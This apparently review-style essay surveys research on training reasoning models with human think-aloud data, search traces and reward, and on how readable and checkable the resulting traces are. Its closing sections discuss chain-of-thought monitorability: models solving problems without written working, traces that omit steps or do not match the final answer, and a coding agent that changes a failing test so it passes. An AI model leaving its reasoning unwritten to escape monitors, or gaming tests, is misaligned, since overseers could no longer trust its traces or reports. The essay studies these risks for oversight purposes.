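Du and colleagues' results show a similar pattern when grouped by who wrote the training text. The student's accuracy was 4% to 6% with the human accounts, 8% to 10% after a Qwen chat model had edited them, about 12% with the chat model's own solutions, and 19% with QwQ's traces. Familiar style could explain most of the rise to 12%, but it can't easily explain the further rise to 19%, because the chat model and QwQ both belong to the student's family. QwQ's traces are nearly three times as long as the chat model's solutions, and their doubts and checks arose while QwQ was working on the problem, whereas the chat model was prompted to include doubts.

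### What people say and what models write

The volunteers' accounts are a poor guide to what a live recording would contain. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving 30 problems that needed no special knowledge: ten word problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. Fifteen language models solved the same problems, and the researchers also examined 192,000 traces by 18 models on other problems.

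GPT-4.1 scored every trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a step, giving each element 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. After the researchers adjusted the scores for trace length, 25 of the elements were more common in the models' traces. People more often mentioned their circumstances and the limits of what they knew or could do. In a problem about a friend who takes days to answer messages, one participant explained why it hurt, while a model wrote about "the user" and listed possible diagnoses.

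The human transcripts averaged 0.41 for checking and 0.22 for backtracking, compared with 0.67 and 0.30 for the models' traces. A developer who wants examples of backtracking would find fewer in these transcripts than in the models' traces. But people leave familiar steps unsaid, as the classic work on verbal reports found, so they may have checked more than they mentioned. The scoring model may also detect these behaviours more readily in another model's stock phrases than in a person's half-sentences.

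The two kinds of record differed more when the answer was wrong. People scored 1.81 for logical coherence when their answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong, while for models the difference was only 0.18. People who were failing also talked more about themselves, saying, for example, that they were not good at this kind of problem. Models that were failing checked less, scoring 0.21 for verification, compared with 0.79 when their answer was right. Human recordings might therefore supply text that model traces lack, in which the person becomes visibly less sure as the reasoning goes wrong.

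People's written thinking might be most useful as training data for problems where nobody can check the answer. On open-ended problems, people kept track of their goals and their own limits slightly more than on word problems, and checked their work about as much. Models did all three less than they did on word problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues think the models learned to check from rewards for verifiable answers. If so, more training of that kind is unlikely to teach them to check open-ended work.

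In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people playing puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 collection. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The dataset has 144 completed games by 64 people, with speech aligned to nearly 137,000 actions. The researchers compared these games with 119 successful games by language models in harnesses.

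When people acted to gain information, they explored without a particular hypothesis 41% of the time, compared with 11% for models. Another 36% of the models' cases combined several purposes, so the real difference may be smaller. People described a rule loosely (for example, that an enemy follows the player) in half of their games, and models did so in 14% of theirs. The human recordings also contain 1,002 failed attempts at a goal or subgoal, and the player recovered from 916 of them. That rate would be lower if the dataset included the games that people gave up.

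A developer might try to avoid the expense by having a model imitate such speech. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested this with 630 remarks by ten students working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark and asked it to continue as a novice. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step and reconstructed the whole solution.

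The model's continuations bore little resemblance to the students' real ones, with a similarity of 0.16 on a scale where 1 means the same content. They also followed from the preceding remark much more smoothly than the students' own words did. Adding the problem statement and the tutor's feedback raised similarity only to 0.19 and doubled this gap in smoothness. The model also predicted that students would get 69% of their next steps right, or 83% with the added information, but they got about 36% right.

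Borchers and colleagues blame training data full of polished expert solutions. They suggest fine-tuning on real think-aloud recordings but didn't try it. They deliberately kept their prompts simple, and more detailed ones might do better. Even so, model-generated imitations of human thinking can't replace recordings until someone shows that the two are similar.

### Training on thinking recorded live

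ByteDance's Seed team trained a model at scale on recordings of people thinking aloud while they played computer games. The model plays by moving the mouse and pressing keys. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that players spoke their thoughts at no fewer than three key moments a minute while software recorded the screen, the controls and the sound. The team chose live speech because they considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thoughts afterwards.

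These recordings cover 500 games and make up 127 billion of more than 500 billion training tokens. Most of those 127 billion must be screen images and actions, because the players rarely had to speak. A language model removed noise from the speech transcripts and made them more logically consistent, and the team moved each thought next to the action it matched best. This editing probably removed some of the hesitation and confusion that sets live speech apart.

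In Minecraft, a small version of the finished model completed 72% of tasks that involve moving around and handling objects, compared with 42% for the best earlier system. But the training data also included 61 billion tokens of silent play and 45 billion tokens of play with reasoning that a model had added later. The experiments in *Game-TARS* vary the amount of data, the loss and how often the model thinks, but they don't compare the players' spoken thoughts with the added reasoning, so they don't show how much the speech contributed.

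No published study appears to have trained a model for mathematics or other reasoning in text on recordings of people thinking aloud as they work. Wurgaft and colleagues have suitable recordings of thousands of attempts at the Game of 24, and algorithm logs for the same game would be easy to make for comparison. In *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have people say what they are about to do before each step of a household task, aiming to train models on the result.

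It is still unknown whether the accounts by Du and colleagues' volunteers made poor training data because humans wrote them or because they were written afterwards. A developer could test this by recording people as they solve problems, having the same people write up the same problems later, and training one student model on each set with its own best learning rate. Training a third student on recordings reworded by a model would show how much of any remaining gap is due to style.

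Live speech could also turn out to be worse training data. A remark like "two atoms" is an honest report, but it omits most of the thinking behind it, and an imitation learner has to predict the words without that thinking. Clean solutions have the same defect. Recordings that come with screen images and actions, or with the solver's written working, are probably safer to start with because they include part of what the speaker leaves out.

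### Inferring the thinking that nobody wrote down

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues instead have a language model read a passage and write down the background knowledge and reasoning its author probably relied on. They then train a second model on the passages with these thoughts inserted, so it learns to produce each thought before the text that depends on it.

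A model can also do this for itself, without a stronger one to help. It proposes several thoughts for the same passage, and the training program chooses among them with weights

$$w_k \propto \frac{p(z_k, x)}{q(z_k \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the passage and $z_k$ is the k-th proposed thought. The numerator is the probability that the model writes that thought and then the passage. The denominator is the probability of proposing the thought after seeing the passage.

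Suppose the passage is the Countdown solution "30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32". The thought "4 × 8 is 32, so I need an 8" gets a high weight because a solver might well have it at the start and it makes the passage easier to predict. A thought that gives away the solution makes the passage even easier to predict, but the division lowers its weight because it is easy to propose with the passage in view and unlikely without it. The model trains on the chosen thoughts, then proposes better ones, and the cycle repeats.

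A model trained on text with added thoughts from a stronger model scored 25.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of unaltered text. A model with a billion parameters also kept improving for at least three rounds of training on thoughts it wrote itself. The method uses text that people had already written, so it needs no volunteers.

A model that reconstructs the thinking behind a finished solution probably won't recover many dead ends. The weights can only select among the thoughts that the model proposes, and a model that can see the solution is unlikely to propose 25 + 3 = 28. For the windmill problem, it might explain why the solution starts with a line that splits the points in half, but it would be less likely to propose the convex hull arguments that most contestants tried first.

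### The objection to copying people at all

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human examples so that people's abilities wouldn't limit the model's. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that such examples are slow to collect and pass on people's biases.

The complaint that people's written thinking is hard to collect is plausible. Du and colleagues collected human accounts for only 50 problems in four rounds of work, while QwQ generated 512 solutions to every problem. A model that faithfully copied people's searches in the Game of 24 would also copy their bias, neglecting division as they did.

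The ceiling matters less for the evidence so far, because none of these models came close to it. The volunteers could solve hard contest problems, but the models trained on their accounts got only about one attempt in twenty right. The ceiling also applies only while a model is trained purely by imitation. Qin and colleagues' search model outperformed the algorithm it had copied once reward training began, and human examples could also serve as a starting point for reward training.

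The text produced by DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between languages. So before R1's main reward training, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style.

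## What does copied backtracking add once a model is trained by reward?

*SED-SFT* (2026) describes copying examples first and then training by reward as now the usual order. Because reward training follows, the copied examples don't have to make the model accurate by themselves, as long as they get it to do useful things often enough for reward to strengthen those behaviors.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a Countdown puzzle, and in 5% of its attempts it goes back after a failure and tries something else. The chance that at least one of the 16 includes a return is

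$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 0.56$$

If an attempt that backtracks succeeds and most of the others fail, training makes all of its tokens more probable, including the ones that say "go back". The model then backtracks in more attempts, which gives training more backtracking to reward. If the model backtracks in only one attempt in 10,000, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes any backtracking is about 0.16%, so training will hardly ever have any to reward.

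### Two small models under the same reward

Gandhi and colleagues found an example of this in the study that the puzzle of making 32 comes from. They gave two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reward training on Countdown. Both scored similarly low at the start. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen's final score was about 60%, and Llama's was about 30%.

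The researchers had a language model count four behaviours in the answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting a subgoal and working backwards from the target. Even before the reward training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which still rarely backtracked.

To test whether this caused the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen behaviours, and fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 of these before the reward training. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reward training. When the examples showed all four behaviours, reward training made backtracking and checking more common, and subgoals and working backwards less common.

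One control set left the reasoning empty, and another replaced it with placeholder text as long as the real examples. Llama ended at about 30% to 35% with either set, so extra tokens alone didn't help. Copying empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped trying the behaviours it had shown before. But examples that showed the behaviours and reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, presumably because the reward stage corrects the answers.

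Gandhi and colleagues also tried to produce the behaviours with more general text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed any of the four behaviours, and had a model rewrite each page as a question, a thought and an answer. They then trained one Llama model on 8.3 million tokens from the pages with the behaviours, and another on the same amount from the pages without them. After reward training, the first model did about as well as Qwen, and the second improved little. However, the instructions for rewriting the pages with the behaviours explicitly asked for those behaviours, so some of the backtracking probably came from the rewriting model.

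The experiments leave out the most important comparison for this question, which is Llama fine-tuned on ordinary clean solutions. Those solutions might also have given reward training something to build on. All five sets of behaviour examples included backtracking, and the controls had no reasoning at all.

### Tree searches rewritten as prose

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did make this comparison in *ASTRO*, at Meta, with a much larger model. They began with a tree search over solutions to mathematics problems. At each point a Llama model proposed eight possible next steps, and the program scored each step by having the model finish the solution 16 times and counting the right answers.

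The researchers then turned each tree into a single text. A program picked a branch with the correct answer and up to two branches with different wrong answers. The text follows a wrong branch to its end, returns to the last step it shares with the next branch, and continues from there. At each return, the researchers inserted a fixed question, "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", and a model wrote the sentence that returns to the earlier step. They also put the question after some good steps, followed by a statement that the work so far was correct, so that the question alone didn't indicate a mistake.

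The student, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, learned from 36,100 of these texts, about a quarter of which had no wrong turns. For comparison, another copy of the model learned from the same number of clean solutions from the same trees. Both then had the same number of steps of reward training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt in a set of 500 competition problems and in two American school competitions:

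| Training | 500 problems | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Clean solutions | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Search texts | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 |
| Clean solutions, then reward | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Search texts, then reward | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 16.3 instead of 13.3.) The full method raised the original model's scores by 16 to 27 points. Reward training after copying clean solutions achieved most of that improvement, and copied backtracking added only 2 to 4 points. The search-trained model stayed ahead on average throughout reward training, which makes its advantage more credible, but the AIME has only 30 problems, so a 2.9-point lead there is less than one problem.

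Kim and colleagues also report that the model backtracked more as reward training went on, and that its scores rose with the number of backtracks, with correlations above 0.8. This is weak evidence that backtracking caused the improvement, since anything else that grew during training would also correlate with the scores. Answer length, for instance, grew from under 2,000 tokens to about 6,000.

The gap is much smaller than the one between Gandhi and colleagues' primed and unprimed Llama models. A model that already solves two thirds of the problems can improve a lot through reward training by making its ordinary steps more reliable. In Countdown, a small model that writes down one guess and stops is unlikely to find the solution, even if its arithmetic is good.

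### How many returns should the examples contain?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of returns on three kinds of puzzle. In Arc 1D, the easiest, the solver sees how some rows of coloured cells change and applies the same rule to a new row. The others were Countdown with four to six numbers and Sudoku with 30 to 60 empty cells. Programs wrote the solutions and added a set number of wrong branches, each followed by a return to the last good step. These are the scores, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after reward training:

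| Copied examples | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.4 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Clean solutions | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| One return | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| Two returns (five in Sudoku) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 |
| Three returns (ten in Sudoku) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

On Countdown, copying clean solutions left the model worse off than reward training alone, while copying examples with a single backtrack added more than 20 points. The answer lengths suggest that reward training increased backtracking only in the model that had already copied some. The model that had copied clean solutions averaged 109 tokens per answer, enough for little more than one attempt. The one that had copied a single backtrack averaged 796, although an example with one backtrack takes only a few lines.

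A larger Qwen model and a small Llama model also did best when the examples contained no backtracks for Arc 1D, one for Countdown, and five or more for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need examples with more backtracks. That may be right, but they compared only three kinds of puzzle, and the zeros for Sudoku show that training was unstable.

The design may also explain why three returns did so badly on Countdown. Every example in a set has the same number of wrong branches, so a model trained on the set with three learns to reach the right answer after exactly three failures. It may then add unneeded wrong branches before it solves an easy puzzle. Examples in which the number of returns varies, and each return comes where a solver actually got stuck, could give a different result.

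Reward training alone produced some backtracking on Countdown, but it was poor. In one printed answer, the model tries to make 194 from 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. It usually restarts the whole calculation instead of going back one step, and it reaches 98 twice by adding the same numbers. On most of the other tasks, the model did not backtrack.

Cai and colleagues also shuffled their best examples, so that each puzzle came with another puzzle's reasoning and answer. Reward training then achieved almost nothing. Wrong reasoning about the right puzzle had done little harm, so the examples apparently have to address the given puzzle, but don't have to solve it correctly. The maze models that learned from swapped logs were still trained on the correct path for each maze.

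A small extra test on competition mathematics compared textbook solutions with versions in which a stronger model had inserted one mistake and its correction. A model with half a billion parameters reached 20.8% when its training began with the textbook solutions and 25.7% when it began with the altered ones. The inserted mistakes may not explain the gain, because the stronger model also rewrote the solutions, and paraphrasing human solutions had been enough to improve the models that Chandra and colleagues trained.

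### Why clean solutions may teach no way back

Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that, in one simple setting, training on clean solutions teaches a model nothing about backtracking. The setting is a fork with W corridors, one of which leads to the target. Each corridor has K stages, and each stage has two rooms with L parallel doors between them. A single door leads from one stage to the next.

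Someone who has walked to the end of the wrong corridor has to come all the way back. At the near room of each stage, only one door leads towards the fork, while L doors lead the wrong way again. With five parallel doors, a walker who chooses at random goes the right way one time in six, and has to keep doing so through every stage. Shortest paths to the target never include a walk back, so a model that copies them still chooses at random there. The average time to reach the target grows in proportion to

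$$W\cdot L^{K}\ \text{(clean solutions)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W\cdot K\ \text{(reward)}$$

With three corridors of ten stages and five doors, the first is about 29 million and the second is 30, leaving out constant factors.

The reward in the proof gives credit for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for every step. Since a random walker reaches the target eventually, the model learns to come straight back from a dead end because of the step penalty. This works because the starting model wanders and so already turns back sometimes, as Qwen did and Llama hardly did. Wei and Kim also prove that a new model can learn to return efficiently by copying the reward-trained model's walks, so imitation is enough if the examples include the way back.

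Their model is far simpler than a language model. It chooses each move based only on the previous one and has no way to tell which corridor is right. A language model that has learned from clean solutions to recognise the right corridor would need to backtrack less often.

### Reward with no copied reasoning

A model does not have to copy backtracking before it is trained by reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no fine-tuning on worked reasoning, yet it reached 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, it began to think at greater length, recheck its steps and rethink its approach during training, though nobody had programmed it to. R1, which started from copied examples and went through several further stages, scored 79.8% on the same test in *DeepSeek-R1*. For a model that strong, the copied start seems to have improved readability more than accuracy.

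But R1-Zero had copied a great deal before its reward training began. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that it was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text. Backtracking is infrequent in mathematical web pages, but a large enough training set will still contain many examples, along with forum threads and arguments in which people change their minds. Qwen's early lead over Llama shows how much base models can differ in this respect, even if nobody intended the difference.

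DeepSeek's results with a smaller model point to the same conclusion. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only by reward scored 47.0% on the AIME, while one trained to copy R1's output scored 72.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, since R1's traces contain much else that a smaller model could use.

Longer answers aren't proof of better search either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in DeepSeek's training formula that can make wrong answers increasingly long. The formula spreads an attempt's penalty over all its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one.

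AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, started from random play and used no human examples. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used a search guided by its network to explore possible continuations. The network then trained to predict which moves the search had favoured and who would win the game. This training improved the network, which in turn improved the search that produced the next round of training data. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

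DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network could beat it after a day of self-play. This is the best-known evidence that human examples can limit a learner.

AlphaGo Zero still learned by outcome imitation, since its network copied the search's conclusions but not the search itself. The network did not need to learn backtracking because the search program did it, both in training and in play. The program could also try any legal move and score every finished game exactly. A language model that writes its own search can only try alternatives it already has some chance of writing. Kim and colleagues used the same family of tree search, but they copied the wrong branches into the text and did not use the search program afterwards.

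### Does imitation narrow what reward can find?

Copied examples can also take options away from a model. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve* with arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 10. They used made-up names for the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. For example, if an unknown number plus 3 plus 1 makes 3, a solver can work backwards: 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = 10.

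In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture of the two. All three versions got about 80% on short problems. After reward training on longer problems, the forward-only model scored about 60% and the backward-only model about 50%, because neither improved on the problems that didn't suit its method. The model trained on both methods scored at least 95% on problems suited to either one, having learned which method to use on which problems. No new method appeared in any of the runs.

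A model may backtrack more during reward training because its training problems reward backtracking, and it may backtrack less on other problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose problems so that 90% suited forward reasoning, the model matched its method to the problems and used forward reasoning about 90% of the time.

The amount of imitation matters as well as its variety. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), models learned to navigate software screens. The model that made one pass through the examples started the reward stage with lower scores than models that made more passes, up to five, but it finished with the highest. In *SPEAR* (2026), the best result on competition mathematics came from using 30% of the problems for imitation and the rest for reward. More imitation also meant fewer problems for the reward stage, so either could explain the decline beyond 30%. The fine-tuning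 method in *PriFT* (2026) produced a better model at first, but reward training then improved it less, especially when the model had 16 attempts.

However, imitation doesn't always narrow a model. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites findings that copying a stronger model can widen the range of correct solutions a student can produce. Copied search may also narrow a model less than clean solutions do, since Qin and colleagues' search-trained model developed new ways to search once reward training began.

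Starting with copied examples sometimes hardly affects the final score. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a model that looks up facts to answer questions. The model ended up about equally accurate with or without copied examples, but without them, training occasionally collapsed and the model wrote commands that no program could run.

Imitation can also reduce the backtracking that a model already does. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses 80 physics problems to compare a small reasoning model with two versions of it, one trained further by imitation and the other by reward. Imitation made the traces longer but cut the backtracking frequency from 24.2 to 14.4. Reward training left the total about the same and moved more of the backtracking to problems the model could solve.

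## Can people follow and check the reasoning that each choice produces?

So far, we have judged a training text by how many problems the student solves after learning from it. But people who rely on a model's answers may also want to read its reasoning, which tends to resemble the text the model learned from.

A reader may want to check that a solution is right, or to understand how the model found it. The clean solution is enough to check that 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32, because it has only three steps, each using the result of the one before. But it doesn't show why anyone would start with 30 − 25. The search trace helps explain this by showing that the obvious route, 25 + 3 + 4, leaves the 30 unused. However, a reader who only wants to check the answer has to find the three lines that matter among about a dozen in the trace.

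Real traces are much longer. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), language models divided 1,260 traces into steps of about a sentence and marked how each step depends on earlier ones. QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps per problem on competition mathematics. Most of the wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces played no part in the final answer, and the models often corrected a mistake within a few steps. A reader who stops at the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did, would therefore reject many traces whose answers follow from sound steps.

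### The case for steps that people understand

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022) for building AI systems from steps that people understand. People can trust a system because its results have been good, or because each part of its method makes sense. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

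Stuhlmüller and Byun would break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for papers, check whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that aren't, and combine the rest. People can demonstrate or grade each of these tasks. This works even when nobody can observe the outcome in time, as with the effects of a policy over decades. It also leaves no overall score for the system to game.

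Both advantages extend to imitation, since a model that only copies demonstrations needs no outcomes and has no score to game. But the argument doesn't require dead ends, and it supports training on textbook solutions with well-explained steps at least as well as training on search traces. The source of the demonstrations also matters. If a student copies R1's traces, it copies text that R1 developed under rewards for right answers, so nobody chose the steps because they made sense.

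The rest of the argument requires someone to judge the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun want a reason to believe that each part does its job well. Grading the steps can provide one, but imitation alone can't, because it trains the model to copy bad steps in the data just as it does good ones.

Reward training after imitation weakens the argument further, because it brings back a score that the model can game. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure, and that its parts then lose their separate meanings. They hope that a system built from understandable steps could reject changes that make it harder to understand. One commenter replied that its operators would still face strong pressure to optimise for results, and the popularity of reward training since then supports this prediction. Another comment on Ought's post suggests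 that people's limited supervision time may be better used to specify the desired outcome.

### Is the clearest text also the best to learn from?

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this with questions about overlapping dates, such as which position a French politician held while he was in the European Parliament. Four student models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on each of four kinds of trace. The first was R1's own reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were summaries of R1's traces in under 100 words and explanations of R1's answers. A rule-based program wrote the fourth, which names the type of overlap and quotes the relevant facts.

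Three of the four students did best when trained on R1's traces, and the program's traces were among the worst to train on. In their other paper, Bhambri and colleagues report that two small students scored lower after training on the program's traces (52.9% and 39.6%) than after training on answers alone (60.3% and 44.7%). For a student with 8 billion parameters, the difference was under one point.

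The researchers also recruited 100 people in the United States, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five examples and gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| | R1's trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
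| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these medians, but figures like 3.46 look more like averages.)

Although R1's traces were the best for training, readers rated them the worst to read. These ratings measure how readers felt about the text, and nobody tested whether they could spot a wrong answer. For the question about the politician, the program's trace has about 40 words and quotes one fact, that he was general secretary of his party at the time. R1's trace has more than 300 words. It also includes the fact that he was an ordinary member of the party throughout, so the question arguably has two answers, and that the record lists some implausible jobs, including Anglican bishop. The program's trace omits these details, yet readers gave such traces high marks for having no gaps.

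The four kinds of trace also differ in length, wording and author, so the study can't show whether the rejected options in R1's traces helped the students. And these questions require little more than looking up dates.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, kept the content much more constant. They wanted companies to be able to show customers a model's reasoning without letting competitors train on it. Their method, PART, removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. In the Countdown puzzle, the result might be:

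> 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32.

A person can read the first sentence and check it against the second. A model that has learned to write like this must write the 8 before it has written out either sum. Choosing the first node in the path-star puzzle is difficult for the same reason.

Five students of different sizes and types averaged 6 to 11 percentage points lower on mathematics, programming and science tests when they learned from the rewritten traces. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 69.8% to 63.7%. Ding and colleagues report results only for the two changes together. The new order probably caused most of the drop, since removing words like "wait" had little effect on students' scores in the experiments described earlier.

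In 31 questionnaires, most readers judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. Readers weren't asked which were easier to follow or to check. Two texts with nearly the same information can evidently differ a lot as training data. The rewriting instructions didn't include removing failed attempts, so we can learn little about dead ends from this result.

### How readable are the traces of current models?

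*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) scores reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. If a model has to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and writes only that it must compute √25 = 5, the trace gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage. Wrong turns do not lower the scores. One example trace gives the correct derivation, then rejects it in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and still gets full marks because the final answer is 5.

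Emmons and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade traces from five reasoning models on difficult problems that the models had answered correctly. Every model scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. R1 scored 99.2% and 98.1%, although Bhambri and colleagues' readers found its traces tiring and gave them the lowest ratings for completeness. Both results can be right, because the grading deliberately didn't penalise length and a language model doesn't get tired. It may also fill in missing steps that a person couldn't.

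Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a weaker model could use a reasoning trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models and had small language models finish the problem after seeing longer and longer opening portions of a trace. They then averaged the small models' accuracy.

The most accurate of the 12 models, gpt-oss-120b, came 11th on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and R1 third, although both write long, repetitive traces. Longer traces generally helped the small models more, so wrong turns and repetition evidently don't stop a weak model from benefiting. A short trace may leave out steps that a strong model can do internally but a weak one can't.

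This affected checking too. A small model was much better at judging whether mathematical reasoning was correct when the traces came from R1 than when they came from gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0.85 on R1's traces and 0.47 on gpt-oss-120b's, on a scale where 1 means it flagged every wrong trace and no right ones. But gpt-oss was the better teacher in the earlier comparison, so here too the better training text was harder to check. On science questions, the measure didn't predict how well small models could check a trace once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because the models lacked the necessary facts. The researchers didn't test human readers.

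Rewarding correct answers does not directly train a model to write clearly, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages showed. When Roytburg and colleagues compared only traces with correct answers, they also found that three models used to score other models' output gave almost no credit for traces that helped weak readers.

Some evidence suggests that wording can drift during training. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, has read many traces from OpenAI's models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that he saw words such as "illusions" and "marinade" become far more frequent during training. He estimated that they kept roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise unclear. This is one expert's impression, but it comes from watching models change during training, whereas the scores above compare finished models.

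Traces may also become less complete. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text can also solve more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A model that can do this much work internally can leave large gaps in its trace and still get the answer right, even if every sentence it writes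 is clear.

### A full trace followed by a clean write-up

A developer can train a model to work through the whole search and then write a clean solution that is short enough for a reader to check. For the Countdown puzzle, the solution adds three lines to the search trace. The search should come first, because otherwise the model would have to solve the puzzle before it had searched. Many reasoning models already work roughly like this. Bhambri and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models write a trace, a summary and an answer, and that the summary is meant for people.

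Someone who reads only the write-up can check the steps in it, but can't see whether they match the trace. Emmons and colleagues found cases where gpt-oss-120b gave a solution that its trace never mentioned, and others where Gemini 2.5 Flash argued for one answer and then gave another. (Whether even the full trace reflects what produced the answer is a separate question.)

Summaries also leave out a lot and can introduce mistakes. Ding and colleagues found close matches for 91% of the pieces of the original traces in PART's rewritten versions, but for only 18% in summaries. In both the summary and the explanation of the French politician example, he joins another party after leaving the European Parliament. R1's trace gives only the year he joined, so GPT-4o-mini must have added the rest, and a reader without the trace could not tell.

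Leaving out the dead ends doesn't affect whether a Countdown answer is right, because 8 × 4 is 32 however the solver found it. But if the answer is that a puzzle has no solution, the failed attempts are the proof, and readers can't check a write-up that omits them.

In data analysis, the number of failed attempts can change what a correct result means. Suppose a model tests 20 unrelated hypotheses on data that contain no real effects, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The chance that at least one test looks significant is

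$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If the write-up presents only that test, a reader can verify every calculation in it and still believe in an effect that doesn't exist. The full trace would show the other 19 tests.

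## Does a written search show an overseer what the model is doing?

When a model acts on its own, an overseer wants to know what it is about to do and why, as well as whether its answer is right. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the system's actions, its reasoning trace or both.

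A programming agent that has to make a failing test pass can repair the code, or it can change the test so that it no longer checks anything. An agent trained on clean solutions writes out the repair, and the overseer can't tell from the text whether the network came close to changing the test. If the developer uses best-of-n sampling, the agent may have changed the test in three of ten attempts, but only someone who keeps the discarded attempts will find out. An agent trained on search traces might write that it could change the test, then reject the idea because the user wants working code. The overseer would learn that this agent knows about the shortcut and may take it on a harder problem.

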